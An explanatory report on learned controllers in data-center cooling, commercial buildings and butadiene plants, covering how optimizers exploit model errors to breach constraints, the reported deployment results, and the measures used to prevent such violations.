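# How deployed learned plant controllers were kept from exploiting errors in their models

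## How a plant controller comes to exploit its model's errors

In an industrial plant, whether it distils chemicals or cools a building, automatic controllers adjust valves, pumps and fans in response to measured temperatures, flows and levels. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for those adjustments by hand or derived them from equations. A learned controller instead uses a model or policy fitted to records of the plant or to simulator runs. Google has used learned controllers to cool data centers. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane have tested one in commercial buildings, and the Japanese automation company Yokogawa has run one on a chemical distillation column.

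A learned controller of this kind saves energy or material by searching for the action that its model predicts will use the least while staying within the limits. Every model is wrong somewhere, so some actions look efficient and safe only because the model is wrong about them. The search can't distinguish these from actions that really are efficient and safe, so it selects both kinds.

### The layers of control in a plant

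PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loops are the lowest level of plant control. Each loop holds one measured quantity at a target value, the setpoint, by computing a correction from the present deviation, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A loop might hold chilled water at 44°F by opening and closing a valve. Yokogawa (2022), in the announcement of its distillation test, notes that PID loops work poorly when several outside disturbances occur at once or the target changes often, and that operators then intervene manually.

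Advanced process control (APC) works one level above the PID loops. It uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends setpoints to the loops in real time, which lets the plant run closer to its limits. According to Yokogawa, it performs poorly during rapid vaporization, large changes in the material's composition and changes in the machinery.

The distributed control system (DCS) is the plant's ordinary computer control, which runs the control loops and gives operators their screens and alarms. It also includes interlocks, fixed rules that block an operation or shut equipment down when a condition is not met. Emergency shutdown devices back up the interlocks. Both act regardless of commands from the layers above them, but engineers usually set them to prevent accidents and damage, so they may not trip when cooling water is a degree or two too warm or a batch is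 slightly out of specification.

A learned controller can work at more than one level of a plant's control system. BCOOLER, the controller from the DeepMind, Google and Trane tests, mostly chose setpoints. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) lists its twelve actions: water temperatures, a pump flow and a pressure difference, plus how many chillers, towers and pumps to run. The building's own control system then checked the commands and carried them out. The data-center controller described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) worked similarly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions, software picked the one that used the least energy within the constraints, and the local control system verified it.

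Yokogawa's controller moved valves directly. Neither PID nor APC had managed that part of the column, and operators had been judging the valve openings themselves. What an error can do depends on whether the controller moves valves or chooses setpoints. A setpoint controller has PID loops beneath it that absorb small disturbances, though they will hold a bad setpoint as tightly as a good one, while a controller that moves valves directly has no such loops.

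### Objectives, constraints and the places where a model fails

The controller repeatedly solves an optimization problem. Its objective is the quantity it minimizes or maximizes, which for BCOOLER was the plant's energy use. A constraint is a limit the plant must stay within, and Luo and colleagues use two kinds. An action constraint limits the command itself, such as a chiller setpoint between 40 and 52°F, and software can check it before sending the command. An outcome constraint, which they call an observation constraint, limits what the plant does afterwards, such as the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes. The controller has to predict that outcome, so a wrong prediction can let through a command that breaks the limit.

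Disturbances make it impossible to be certain of outcomes, so limits on them are often stated as probabilities in the theory. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write an outcome limit as a requirement that the plant stay within its range with probability at least 1 − δ. They also distinguish randomness inside a known model from doubt about whether the model has the right structure, because a controller can satisfy the probability limit by a wide margin inside a model that is wrong.

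Let *s* be the state of the plant, *a* an action, *c*(*s*, *a*) the resulting outcome, and *u* the upper limit on that outcome. The model predicts the outcome as *ĉ*(*s*, *a*). The controller looks for the cheapest action with *ĉ*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *u*, but the action is safe only if *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *u*.

The model-error region is the set of state-action pairs for which the model predicts badly, usually because its data include few examples of them. In constraint exploitation, the optimizer drifts toward actions that look favorable and permitted only because the model misjudges a constraint. It ends at an action where *ĉ*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *u* < *c*(*s*, *a*), meaning that the predicted value is within the limit *u* but the true value exceeds it.

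A setpoint of 45°F may be common in the plant's records yet never occur there together with a hot afternoon and a single running chiller. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) looked for such gaps in about 10,000 records from a sulfur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy. Their model of the unit had 20 inputs. The data contained several persistent holes and a separate cluster, so keeping each input within its usual range would not have restricted the model to combinations the data covered.

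### An illustrative case: the 49°F setpoint

A hypothetical cooling plant saves energy by raising the setpoint of its chilled water, because warmer water takes less chilling. The water it supplies must stay at or below 48°F. The controller's model is accurate for setpoints from 42 to 46°F, the range covered by the plant's records, but above 46°F it underestimates how much the water warms. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and energy use is scaled to equal 100 at a setpoint of 46°F.

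| Setpoint (°F) | Supply water, model (°F) | Supply water, plant (°F) | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 104 |
| 46 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 100 |
| 47 | 46.9 | 47.4 | 98 |
| 48 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 96 |
| 49 | 47.8 | 49.4 | 94 |
| 50 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 92 |

The search discards every setpoint whose predicted water temperature is above 48°F, which removes 50°F. It then picks the remaining setpoint that uses the least energy, 49°F. The model predicts water at 47.8°F, but the plant delivers it at 49.4°F, which is 1.4 degrees over the limit. The best setpoint that actually keeps the water within the limit is 47°F. Choosing 49°F instead saves another four points of energy, but only by breaking the limit.

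Energy use falls with every degree, so the search always raises the temperature until the predicted constraint stops it, here at 49°F. If the model puts that limit too high, the search also goes too high. With steps of a tenth of a degree, it would continue to 49.4°F.

If the model had erred the other way and predicted 51°F at a setpoint of 49°F, the search would have rejected that setpoint, and the plant would at worst have lost some savings. Because the search filters out actions the model is too cautious about but can still choose those it is too permissive about, a model whose errors average out to zero can still produce violations. An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning, since the records available for testing all lie between 42 and 46°F.

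BCOOLER did something similar on a real plant, and it was right. Luo and colleagues describe periods when the controller was pushing the supply water up to its limit of 45°F. A sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so a chiller setpoint of 45°F gave water at only 43°F. BCOOLER had learned the offset from data and set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to 45°F. Luo and colleagues also show a recalibration that shifted the chillers' readings in one jump. If a technician had removed the 2°F offset overnight, the 47°F setpoint would have put the water over the limit until the model learned the change. They do not report that this happened, but a controller that operates right at a limit depends on small details of its model staying true.

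*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies a broader problem, model exploitation. Let *J* be the total reward a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can expect in reality, and *Ĵ* the total the model predicts. The model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, so that *J*(π) > *J*(π′) but *Ĵ*(π′) > *Ĵ*(π). In the cooling plant, "hold 47°F" and "hold 49°F" are such a reversed pair if the reward includes a penalty for warm water. The paper proves that if the controller can choose from a continuous range of policies, every imperfect model contains a reversed pair, except in trivial cases and where the model happens to rank all policies correctly. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions. It shows only that a reversed pair exists, and the loss from it might be tiny.

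The loss is also bounded. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest gap between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, then when the model ranks one policy above another, the preferred policy can be worse in reality by at most about δ times the square of the planning horizon. That is 100δ for ten steps and 10,000δ for a hundred, so planning over fewer steps helps a good deal. But δ is the largest error anywhere, so a single badly learned region can make the bound too loose to be useful, and the model of the 49°F plant has such a region.

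### Violations with other causes

Plants break limits for many reasons besides a controller exploiting model errors, including weather. At Yokogawa's column, rain and snow could suddenly change the air temperature and upset the control.

*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017), a Google study prompted by data-center cooling, separates random disturbance from model error. The next state is *Ax* + *Bu* + ξ, where *x* is the current state, *u* is the action (fan speed and water flow in the experiments) and ξ is random noise. The matrices *A* and *B* have to be estimated, and the error in the estimates shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. More data doesn't reduce the noise, so occasional constraint violations would occur even with a perfect model.

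In practice, an exploited model error should recur each time the search returns to the same action and always push the temperature past the limit, whereas a disturbance can occur at any setpoint and push the temperature either way. The two can also combine, because a controller that aims for 47.8°F under a limit of 48°F leaves only 0.2°F of room for a warm gust.

Even with a perfect model, a controller can exceed a limit if it plans only one step ahead. Lu and colleagues construct a small noise-free system in which one quantity has a limit of 1. The first action lowers that quantity to 1/4, which looks very safe, but it also changes a second quantity in a way that raises the first to 9/8 on the next step, whatever the controller does.

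Badly written constraints are a different fault, and a more accurate model doesn't fix them. If the engineers of the invented plant had typed 50°F where they meant 48°F, the controller could satisfy all its constraints and still overheat the building. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable but struggled to write down all their limits in advance. Some limits were so tight that both BCOOLER and the conventional controller violated them.

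The research literature distinguishes reward hacking, which exploits a flawed objective, from model exploitation, which exploits a flawed model, but not consistently. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward hacking" for the exploitation of model errors. This usage is partly justified, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking, although the reverse does not hold.

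Finally, a controller can exploit its model's errors without any intent to do so. The procedure that chose 49°F only filters and sorts a table, which a spreadsheet could do. It has no goal of breaking limits and no representation of getting away with something. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) write in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that any optimization method will automatically exploit the imperfections of a simulator.

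### Two routes to the same problem

A chemical company cannot let a half-trained controller practice on a production plant because it would be unsafe and too expensive. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the two remaining options, which are to train the controller on recorded plant data or to train it in a simulator and then move it to the plant. Both options expose the controller to model errors.

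The cooling controllers fitted a model to plant records and searched it for the best action at each step. Kim and colleagues describe the general method for optimizing against a fixed dataset, which is to train a neural network to predict the outcome and then keep adjusting the input in whatever direction improves the predicted outcome. The second step does not keep the input near the data. The same problem occurs in wing design. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes optimizers that favor designs rare or absent in the training data because prediction errors happen to make those designs look better than they are.

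To measure how far an optimizer can exploit a model's errors, Schweidtmann and colleagues sampled a known mathematical function over eight differently shaped patches, trained a small neural network on each, and had an optimizer find the lowest predicted value. On a banana-shaped patch, when the optimizer could search the whole convex hull of the samples (the smallest convex area containing them all), it chose a point outside the banana where the network predicted −5.2. The error there was 8.52, which puts the true value at about +3.3. When a tighter boundary kept the optimizer close to the samples, the lowest predicted value was −4.3, with an error of 0.11. In three of the eight patches, though, the choice of boundary made almost no difference to the error.

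Another weakness of plant records is that they come from the old controller. Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of data from a rule-based system, in which many of the actions never changed. Their network learned to predict from the state of the plant and often ignored the actions completely, but it still scored well on the records. A model that ignores the actions predicts the same water temperature for a setpoint of 49°F as for 44°F, an extreme version of the error in the table. The general problem is called distribution shift. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the learned policy may meet pairs of state and action that the dataset represents poorly.

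The problem arises with hand-built models as well as neural networks. Process engineers have long optimized against hand-built models, and *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) notes that a mismatch between model and plant leads to operation that is suboptimal and may violate constraints. Correcting the model during optimization does not remove the risk. In a worked example in *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021), the methods that updated the model at each iteration all reached the plant's true optimum, but two of them violated the plant's constraints once on the way, at a point that satisfied the constraints in the updated model.

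Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant from design information and trained its controller there by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The resulting policy turns sensor readings into valve positions. Suppose the simulated column recovered from a low liquid level faster than the real one. A policy that let the level drop to use more waste heat would score well in training but let the level in the real column fall too low.

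Muratore and colleagues, who work on robots, put this into a formula they call the simulation optimization bias. Let *J*(θ) be the true expected score of a policy θ, and *Ĵₙ*(θ) its average score over *n* simulators whose physical parameters, such as mass and friction, are drawn at random. The bias is

E[max *Ĵₙ*(θ)] − max *J*(θ) ≥ 0,

where each maximum runs over all policies. The best score in training is on average at least as high as the best score truly available, because the maximum picks whichever policy the particular draw happens to favor. This holds even if the errors in the parameters lean neither way. The argument does assume that reality is one more draw from the same distribution. It says nothing about physics that the simulator leaves out entirely, and for a distillation column that may well be the larger worry.

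A controller that searches a fitted model makes a prediction at every step, so engineers can compare a predicted 47.8°F with the 49.4°F that the sensor later shows. A policy trained in a simulator outputs only a valve position. Any exploitation happened during training, and there is no forecast to compare with the plant unless someone adds a separate predictor. Some methods combine the two approaches by training a policy inside a model learned from data. According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), the agent in these methods also typically exploits the model's inaccuracies and then does poorly on the real system.

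The deployments used five kinds of measure against these problems, and each would catch the 49°F setpoint at a different point. A better model would have predicted close to 49.4°F. An action limit could have capped the setpoint at 46°F, whatever the model predicted. Rejection under uncertainty discards an action when its predicted result is too uncertain to rely on. An independent check in a separate system can refuse the command or hand the plant to a fallback controller once the water passes 48°F. Staged authority initially leaves the decision with an operator, who might question a setpoint that nobody has ever tried.

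## The deployments and their reported results

Between 2016 and 2023, companies reported on five learned controllers that ran real cooling or chemical equipment. Google built one for the cooling plants of its data centers and another for the server floor. A third, BCOOLER, cooled commercial buildings. The other two run equipment that processes butadiene, a hydrocarbon used in synthetic rubber. Yokogawa developed one with the chemical company JSR, and the oil refiner ENEOS developed the other with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company.

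| Controller | Plant | What it set | How often it acted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, recommendations (2016) | One data center | Cooling-plant settings, through operators | Not stated | 40% less cooling energy |
| Google, direct control (2018) | Several data centers | Cooling-plant settings | Every 5 minutes | Energy per unit of cooling down 12%, later about 30% |
| Google, server floor (2018) | One data center | Fan speeds and water valves | Every 30 seconds | 6% to 9% lower running cost |
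| BCOOLER (2022) | A university campus and a mixed-use building | Setpoints and number of machines running | Every 5 minutes | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Yokogawa and JSR (from 2022) | Butadiene column, Yokkaichi | Two valves | Not stated | About 40% less steam |
| ENEOS and Preferred Networks (from 2021) | Butadiene extraction unit, Kawasaki | Nine valves (twelve in the first trial) | Not stated | Better than manual operation, no figure |

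All of these results come from companies that built or use the systems. The percentages can't be compared directly, because each company measured a different quantity against a different baseline.

### Google's data-center cooling plants

Google began applying machine learning to its data centers around 2014, and DeepMind's researchers joined the work about two years later. The first version only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately, trained on records from thousands of sensors. The ensemble predicted future power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommended action would stay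 within the operating limits.

In a test at one live data center, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Evans and Gao call this result consistent, although they also write "up to 40 percent" in the same post. Their chart of a typical day shows PUE dropping when the recommendations are turned on and jumping back when they are turned off. They don't say how long the test lasted.

They also report a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. This overhead covers the energy used by everything in the building except the computers, including electrical losses that better cooling control can't reduce. If a 40% cut in cooling energy lowers the overhead by 15%, then cooling made up about 37.5% of it. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports the 15% reduction as an improvement in PUE itself, which would be impossible in an efficient building. A PUE of 1.09, the 2025 fleet average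 in Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, would fall to 0.93, but a building can't use less energy in total than its computers do.

The operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. In the 2018 version that Gamble and Gao describe, the commands went straight to the plant, and operators could leave AI control whenever they chose.

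Gamble and Gao measure its performance in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removal. Over nine months, the improvement on the plants' historical performance rose from 12% to around 30%. A hypothetical plant that originally needed 0.60 kW per ton would need 0.53 at launch and 0.42 nine months later. The measure adjusts for how much heat the servers give off, but not for the weather, which affects how much electricity each ton of cooling takes.

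Gamble and Gao's chart runs from September 2017 to July 2018, when the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. They credit the extra data for the improvement. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, described how the controller learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

The 30% figure isn't comparable with the 40% from 2016. The 2016 figure is a reduction in cooling energy, measured at a single test site by switching the recommendations on and off. The 30% comes from comparing energy per ton with a historical baseline, in a system that Google was running at multiple data centers and had restricted to a narrower operating range for safety.

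It's unclear whether Google still uses this controller. Data Centre Magazine describes it in the present tense and says it has run across the global fleet since 2016. That doesn't fit the first-hand accounts, since Evans and Gao had tested it at one data center in 2016, and two years later Gamble and Gao wrote only of "multiple" sites. The Google page that gives the PUE of 1.09 doesn't mention a learned cooling controller, but the page is mostly about clean energy and water, so the omission is only weak evidence that Google has stopped using one. The low PUE is equally weak evidence that Google still does. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark, though savings reported for such systems may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

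### Google's server-floor controller

DeepMind's controller worked on the cooling plant, which makes cold water. A team from Google Research and Google Cloud built a separate controller for the air handling units on the server floor, which use that water to cool the air around the machines. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) presents this second controller as complementary to DeepMind's work.

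The floor had many dozens of units, each with a fan and a water valve. The existing system gave every unit its own PID loop. Because the loops worked independently, some units could run at full capacity while others did very little, and an extra layer of software had to rebalance them. The learned controller chose all the fan speeds and valve openings together. It was meant to maintain target values for the air temperature in the cold aisles between the server racks and for the pressure difference that makes cool air flow over the servers.

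Its model is linear, and far simpler than DeepMind's neural networks:

*x*[*t*] = Σ *A*ₖ *x*[*t*−*k*] + Σ *B*ₖ *u*[*t*−*k*] + *C* *d*[*t*−1], with *k* running from 1 to 5.

Here *x* contains the temperatures and pressures, *u* the fan speeds and valve openings, and *d* the disturbances (the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water). A time step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses the previous two and a half minutes of data. Lazic and colleagues reduced the number of coefficients to learn by assuming that each sensor responds only to nearby units and that identical parts of the floor behave alike. Three hours of random changes to the fans and valves, within a safe range, gave enough data to fit the coefficients, whereas setting up the controls for a new floor usually takes weeks.

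After that the controller used model-predictive control. At each step it computes a sequence of future settings, sends only the first to the equipment, and then repeats the calculation with new sensor readings. The calculation has about 1,200 variables. It minimizes the squared distances of temperature and pressure from their targets, plus a penalty for using fans and water. In the 49°F example, the water temperature could rise freely until it reached a limit, but here the calculation penalizes deviations from the target temperature in either direction. The only hard limits in the calculation apply to the fans and valves.

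To compare costs, the team ran the learned controller for one day with the same type of temperature target as the PID loops, and used a week of PID control as the baseline. They kept only the readings close to target, about 74% of the data for each controller, and sorted them by water temperature and server load.

| Incoming water | Server load (share of maximum) | Cost, PID loops | Cost, learned controller |
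|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All conditions | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The learned controller did worse when the water was cool and the load was low, and much better when the servers were busy. Overall, it reduced the optimizer's cost function, which squares the fan speeds and valve openings, by 18%. The saving in dollars was 6%. A version that controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly, which the PID loops did not do, saved 9.3%. Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

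*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) credits the controller with a "rigorously documented" cost reduction of 17.9%, but that figure matches the squared formula, not the dollar cost. It also cites the paper on the controller as a critique of DeepMind's 40% claim. That paper contains no such critique and mentions DeepMind's work as a demonstration that machine learning can improve PUE.

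### BCOOLER in two commercial buildings

BCOOLER applied DeepMind's approach to buildings that Google did not own. Luo and colleagues tested it on a chiller plant serving several university buildings and on another in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling demand in these buildings changes with the number of people inside, while in a Google data center it is fairly steady. BCOOLER also had more equipment to coordinate, including several chillers.

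Every five minutes BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 of its action constraints. An ensemble of ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the 24 sensor readings that had limits. BCOOLER dropped the combinations whose predicted readings broke a limit or came too close to one. From the rest it normally chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but in 5% of cases it tried a less certain option to learn from it. All this had to finish within a minute. The networks learned from new data every day.

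Luo and colleagues compared the learned controller with Trane's conventional one. The main difficulty was that a building uses more energy on a hot, busy day whichever controller runs it, so they alternated the two daily to give them similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, alternating also gives each controller every day of the week once a fortnight. The water and the building stay warm or cold for a while after a handover, so the analysis excluded the first two hours, which partly reflect the previous controller's decisions.

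Alternation can't make the conditions identical, so they also sorted the remaining hours into groups by outdoor temperature and cooling load. They compared the controllers only within each group, then averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

An invented example shows how much differences in weather can distort the comparison. Suppose the conventional controller uses 100 kW in mild hours and 200 kW in hot ones, while BCOOLER uses 85 kW and 190 kW. By chance, BCOOLER runs for 60 mild hours and 40 hot ones, and the conventional controller runs for 40 mild hours and 60 hot ones. BCOOLER then averages 127 kW and the conventional controller 160 kW, an apparent saving of 21%. But BCOOLER saves only 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones. Each kind of weather makes up half of the total time, so weighting the two savings equally gives a matched saving of 10%, and the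 other 11 percentage points of the apparent saving came from the weather.

Each test lasted about three months, and the savings were 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, but infers this only from the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the sites. The baseline was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the conventional controller while preparing the buildings for the experiment. Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant.

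BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. The BCOOLER paper suggests that on hot days the machines run near full capacity, which leaves the controller few choices. Part of the saving came from often running the cooling towers harder than the conventional rules did. This used more electricity in the towers but sent colder water to the chillers, which saved a larger amount there.

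In one test the cumulative saving grew over time. More training data could explain this, but so could software fixes during the experiment or the arrival of autumn. Luo and colleagues don't try to separate the three. The same problem affects the 2018 data-center curve, which also rose over many months as data accumulated and the seasons changed.

### Yokogawa's distillation column

The column Yokogawa worked on purifies butadiene at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, by separating it from other hydrocarbons. Much of the process was already automatic, but operators still adjusted two valves at one tower about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). The article, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company that now owns the plant. The operators were trying to keep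 the liquid in the tower at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. These aims conflict because the heat that boils the liquid also changes its level. The product also has to stay pure.

The controller came from a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. They tried it first on a training rig with three water tanks and then on a simulated chemical plant. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute says that it can find a robust policy in few trials, even with many sensors and valves. He also says that the key to the method is the design of the reward function, the score that the algorithm is trained to maximize, and that this function should incorporate what process engineers know. Yokogawa's announcements don't include the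 reward function for this column or how often the finished controller moved the valves (the 15-minute interval was the operators').

The project with JSR began in August 2020. Operators first entered the controller's recommendations by hand. The controller then ran the valves itself continuously for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Yokogawa reported that every product met the standard for shipment and that "basically, no human intervention was required". It also claimed energy savings but gave no number.

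After the 35-day test, JSR sold its elastomers (rubber-like materials) business, including the plant, to ENEOS Corporation on April 1, 2022, and the business became ENEOS Materials. Accounts of the test therefore name JSR as the operator, while later ones name ENEOS Materials, but both describe the same column.

The test resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023 it had covered almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller, and reported stable operation across an outdoor temperature range of about 40°C. The same control model had stayed in use even though the maintenance work included modifications to the plant. Yokogawa also reported a 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% is not a saving on the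 whole plant's energy use. The announcement does not describe a matched comparison like BCOOLER's.

By 2026, Sakura had reported more than four years of operation without model-related problems. This period must include the field test, because the controller was not formally adopted until March 2023. It is still by far the longest run reported for any of the five controllers. BCOOLER's published tests lasted three months each, and the cost comparison on Google's server floor used only one day of learned control.

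### The other ENEOS system

ENEOS Corporation, the buyer of JSR's elastomers business, had meanwhile developed its own learned controller with Preferred Networks. It runs a butadiene extraction unit at the Kawasaki refinery. The two projects are easy to confuse because both involve butadiene, an ENEOS company and a 2020 subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, but neither Yokogawa nor FKDPP appears in the published accounts of the Kawasaki project.

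ENEOS and Preferred Networks formed their alliance in 2019 because experienced operators were aging and hard to replace. Process Worldwide's *Autonomous Plant Operations is Now Possible with Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that learned from past plant data, supplemented by simulated data, to predict future sensor values and the valve movements needed in response. In one example, it predicted that a reading would exceed its upper limit if nobody acted, and it adjusted the plant to keep the reading in range. In a two-day trial announced in December 2021, it monitored 25 important quantities and moved 12 valves by itself.

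Continuous operation began in January 2023. By then the system used 363 sensors for its predictions, monitored 13 key quantities and adjusted nine valves, according to Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*. The companies haven't explained why it adjusted fewer valves than in the trial, though nine is still several times as many as at Yokkaichi. They say the system was more economical and efficient than manual operation but give no percentage, and neither account describes what happens when a prediction is wrong. The system is therefore good evidence that such controllers can run at a larger scale, but it tells us almost nothing about how to protect them from errors in their models.

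Sakura called Yokogawa's 35-day run the first reported case of AI directly controlling outputs in a chemical plant. That looks wrong, because ENEOS had announced its trial the month before the run began. The ENEOS trial was far shorter, and nobody described it as reinforcement learning, so Yokogawa may well have been the first to control a chemical plant with that method.

### Whether Google's controller is reinforcement learning

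Yokogawa's controller learned by trial and error in a simulator, so it clearly counts as reinforcement learning. Google's 2018 plant controller is harder to classify. Data Centre Magazine says it learns "through reinforcement learning", but Gamble and Gao never use the term for their method, which chooses actions by predicting their effects.

Rawat counts BCOOLER as a field case of reinforcement learning but declines to count Google's data-center system until a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. Rawat is inconsistent about this, having called the data-center work "earlier reinforcement learning" a few paragraphs before in the same survey. But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, were in a good position to know, and they call BCOOLER's core algorithm "similar" to the one that cooled Google's data centers.

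BCOOLER's networks learn to predict average power use over the 15 minutes after an action, which is ordinary forecasting. Luo and colleagues treat the forecast as an action-value function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which gives the expected result of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the current policy. Choosing the action with the best value produces a better policy if the forecasts are right. That policy generates new data, and the networks learn from those data the next day. Repeatedly improving the policy and retraining the networks in this way is a standard form of reinforcement learning called policy iteration. But BCOOLER does little long-term planning, because 15 minutes is only three of its time steps.

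Google's controller would qualify on the same grounds if it also learned from the results of its own actions. It probably did, given that its training data kept growing while it was in control and that Gamble and Gao say such systems improve with more data. But Gamble and Gao don't describe the training procedure or how far ahead the networks looked, and Rawat is right that the public record doesn't settle the matter. The distinction between model-predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning isn't sharp anyway. Lazic and colleagues use the first term in the title of their paper and the second in the discussion, for the same system.

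Google's two controllers and BCOOLER search a fitted model during operation, while Yokogawa's controller applies a policy trained in a simulator. For constraint exploitation, this difference matters more than whether a system is called reinforcement learning. Google's savings are therefore poor evidence of how well Yokogawa's method works in a chemical plant, even if both systems count as reinforcement learning.

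## Making the model more accurate before and during control

An optimizer can exploit only the errors in its model, so the first protection is a more accurate model. The model has to be accurate for the actions the controller might choose, including ones nobody has tried. In the 49°F example, the model was accurate at every setpoint in the plant's records but wrong at the one the search picked.

Yokogawa's simulator could compute the result of any valve position in any state, but the accuracy of those results depended on its equations. The BCOOLER team had no adequate simulator. Its plant records showed how the plant had actually behaved, apart from sensor faults, but they covered few actions.

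### The simulator of the distillation column

Yokogawa used a commercial plant simulator called OmegaLand. It names only design information as the source of its model, while Control Global describes a dynamic simulator built with actual plant data. Both can be true, since engineers often start from design equations and then adjust the coefficients to fit measurements. Neither account compares the simulated column with the real one.

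*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's later simulator of a cooling plant, which combined equations for chillers, towers and pumps with fluid-flow software. The team checked its results against a large commercial facility in the United States. Their first equation for water flow made it proportional to pump speed. This matched the plant data when as many pumps as chillers were running, but extra pumps delivered less water than the equation predicted, so the team added a correction. A controller trained without the correction could have learned to depend on water that the extra pumps don't deliver.

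After Yokogawa's controller finished training, the project team checked it against past operating data to see whether its control was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and also considered product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behavior was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

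These checks can expose a strange valve movement, but they can't fully test the simulator. If the operators opened a valve to 40% and the controller would have chosen 55%, the records contain the liquid level that followed 40% but not the level that 55% would have produced. Operators first tried the controller's choices on the real column during the review period before direct control, entering them by hand.

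### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa's algorithm, FKDPP, extends an earlier one called Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (KDPP), which Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, developed for robots at the Nara Institute. KDPP gives every action *a* in every state *s* a score, the action preference Ψ(*s*, *a*), and improves the scores over repeated trials:

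1. In the first trial, the algorithm chooses actions at random. In later trials it chooses actions with higher scores more often.
2. It goes through the new records and keeps those that differ enough from its existing reference points, which limits the amount of calculation.
3. For every record so far, it computes a new score, Ψ(*s*, *a*) + *r* + γ*M*(*s*′) − *M*(*s*). Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. *M* is the average score of the actions available in a state, weighted toward the better ones.
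4. It fits a smooth function to the new scores, using a kernel, a formula for how similar two situations are. This lets it estimate scores for situations it has not met.

The third step raises an action's score if the result was better than expected from the state, and lowers it if the result was worse. It adds each correction to the old score, so one misleading trial can't easily outweigh the earlier ones.

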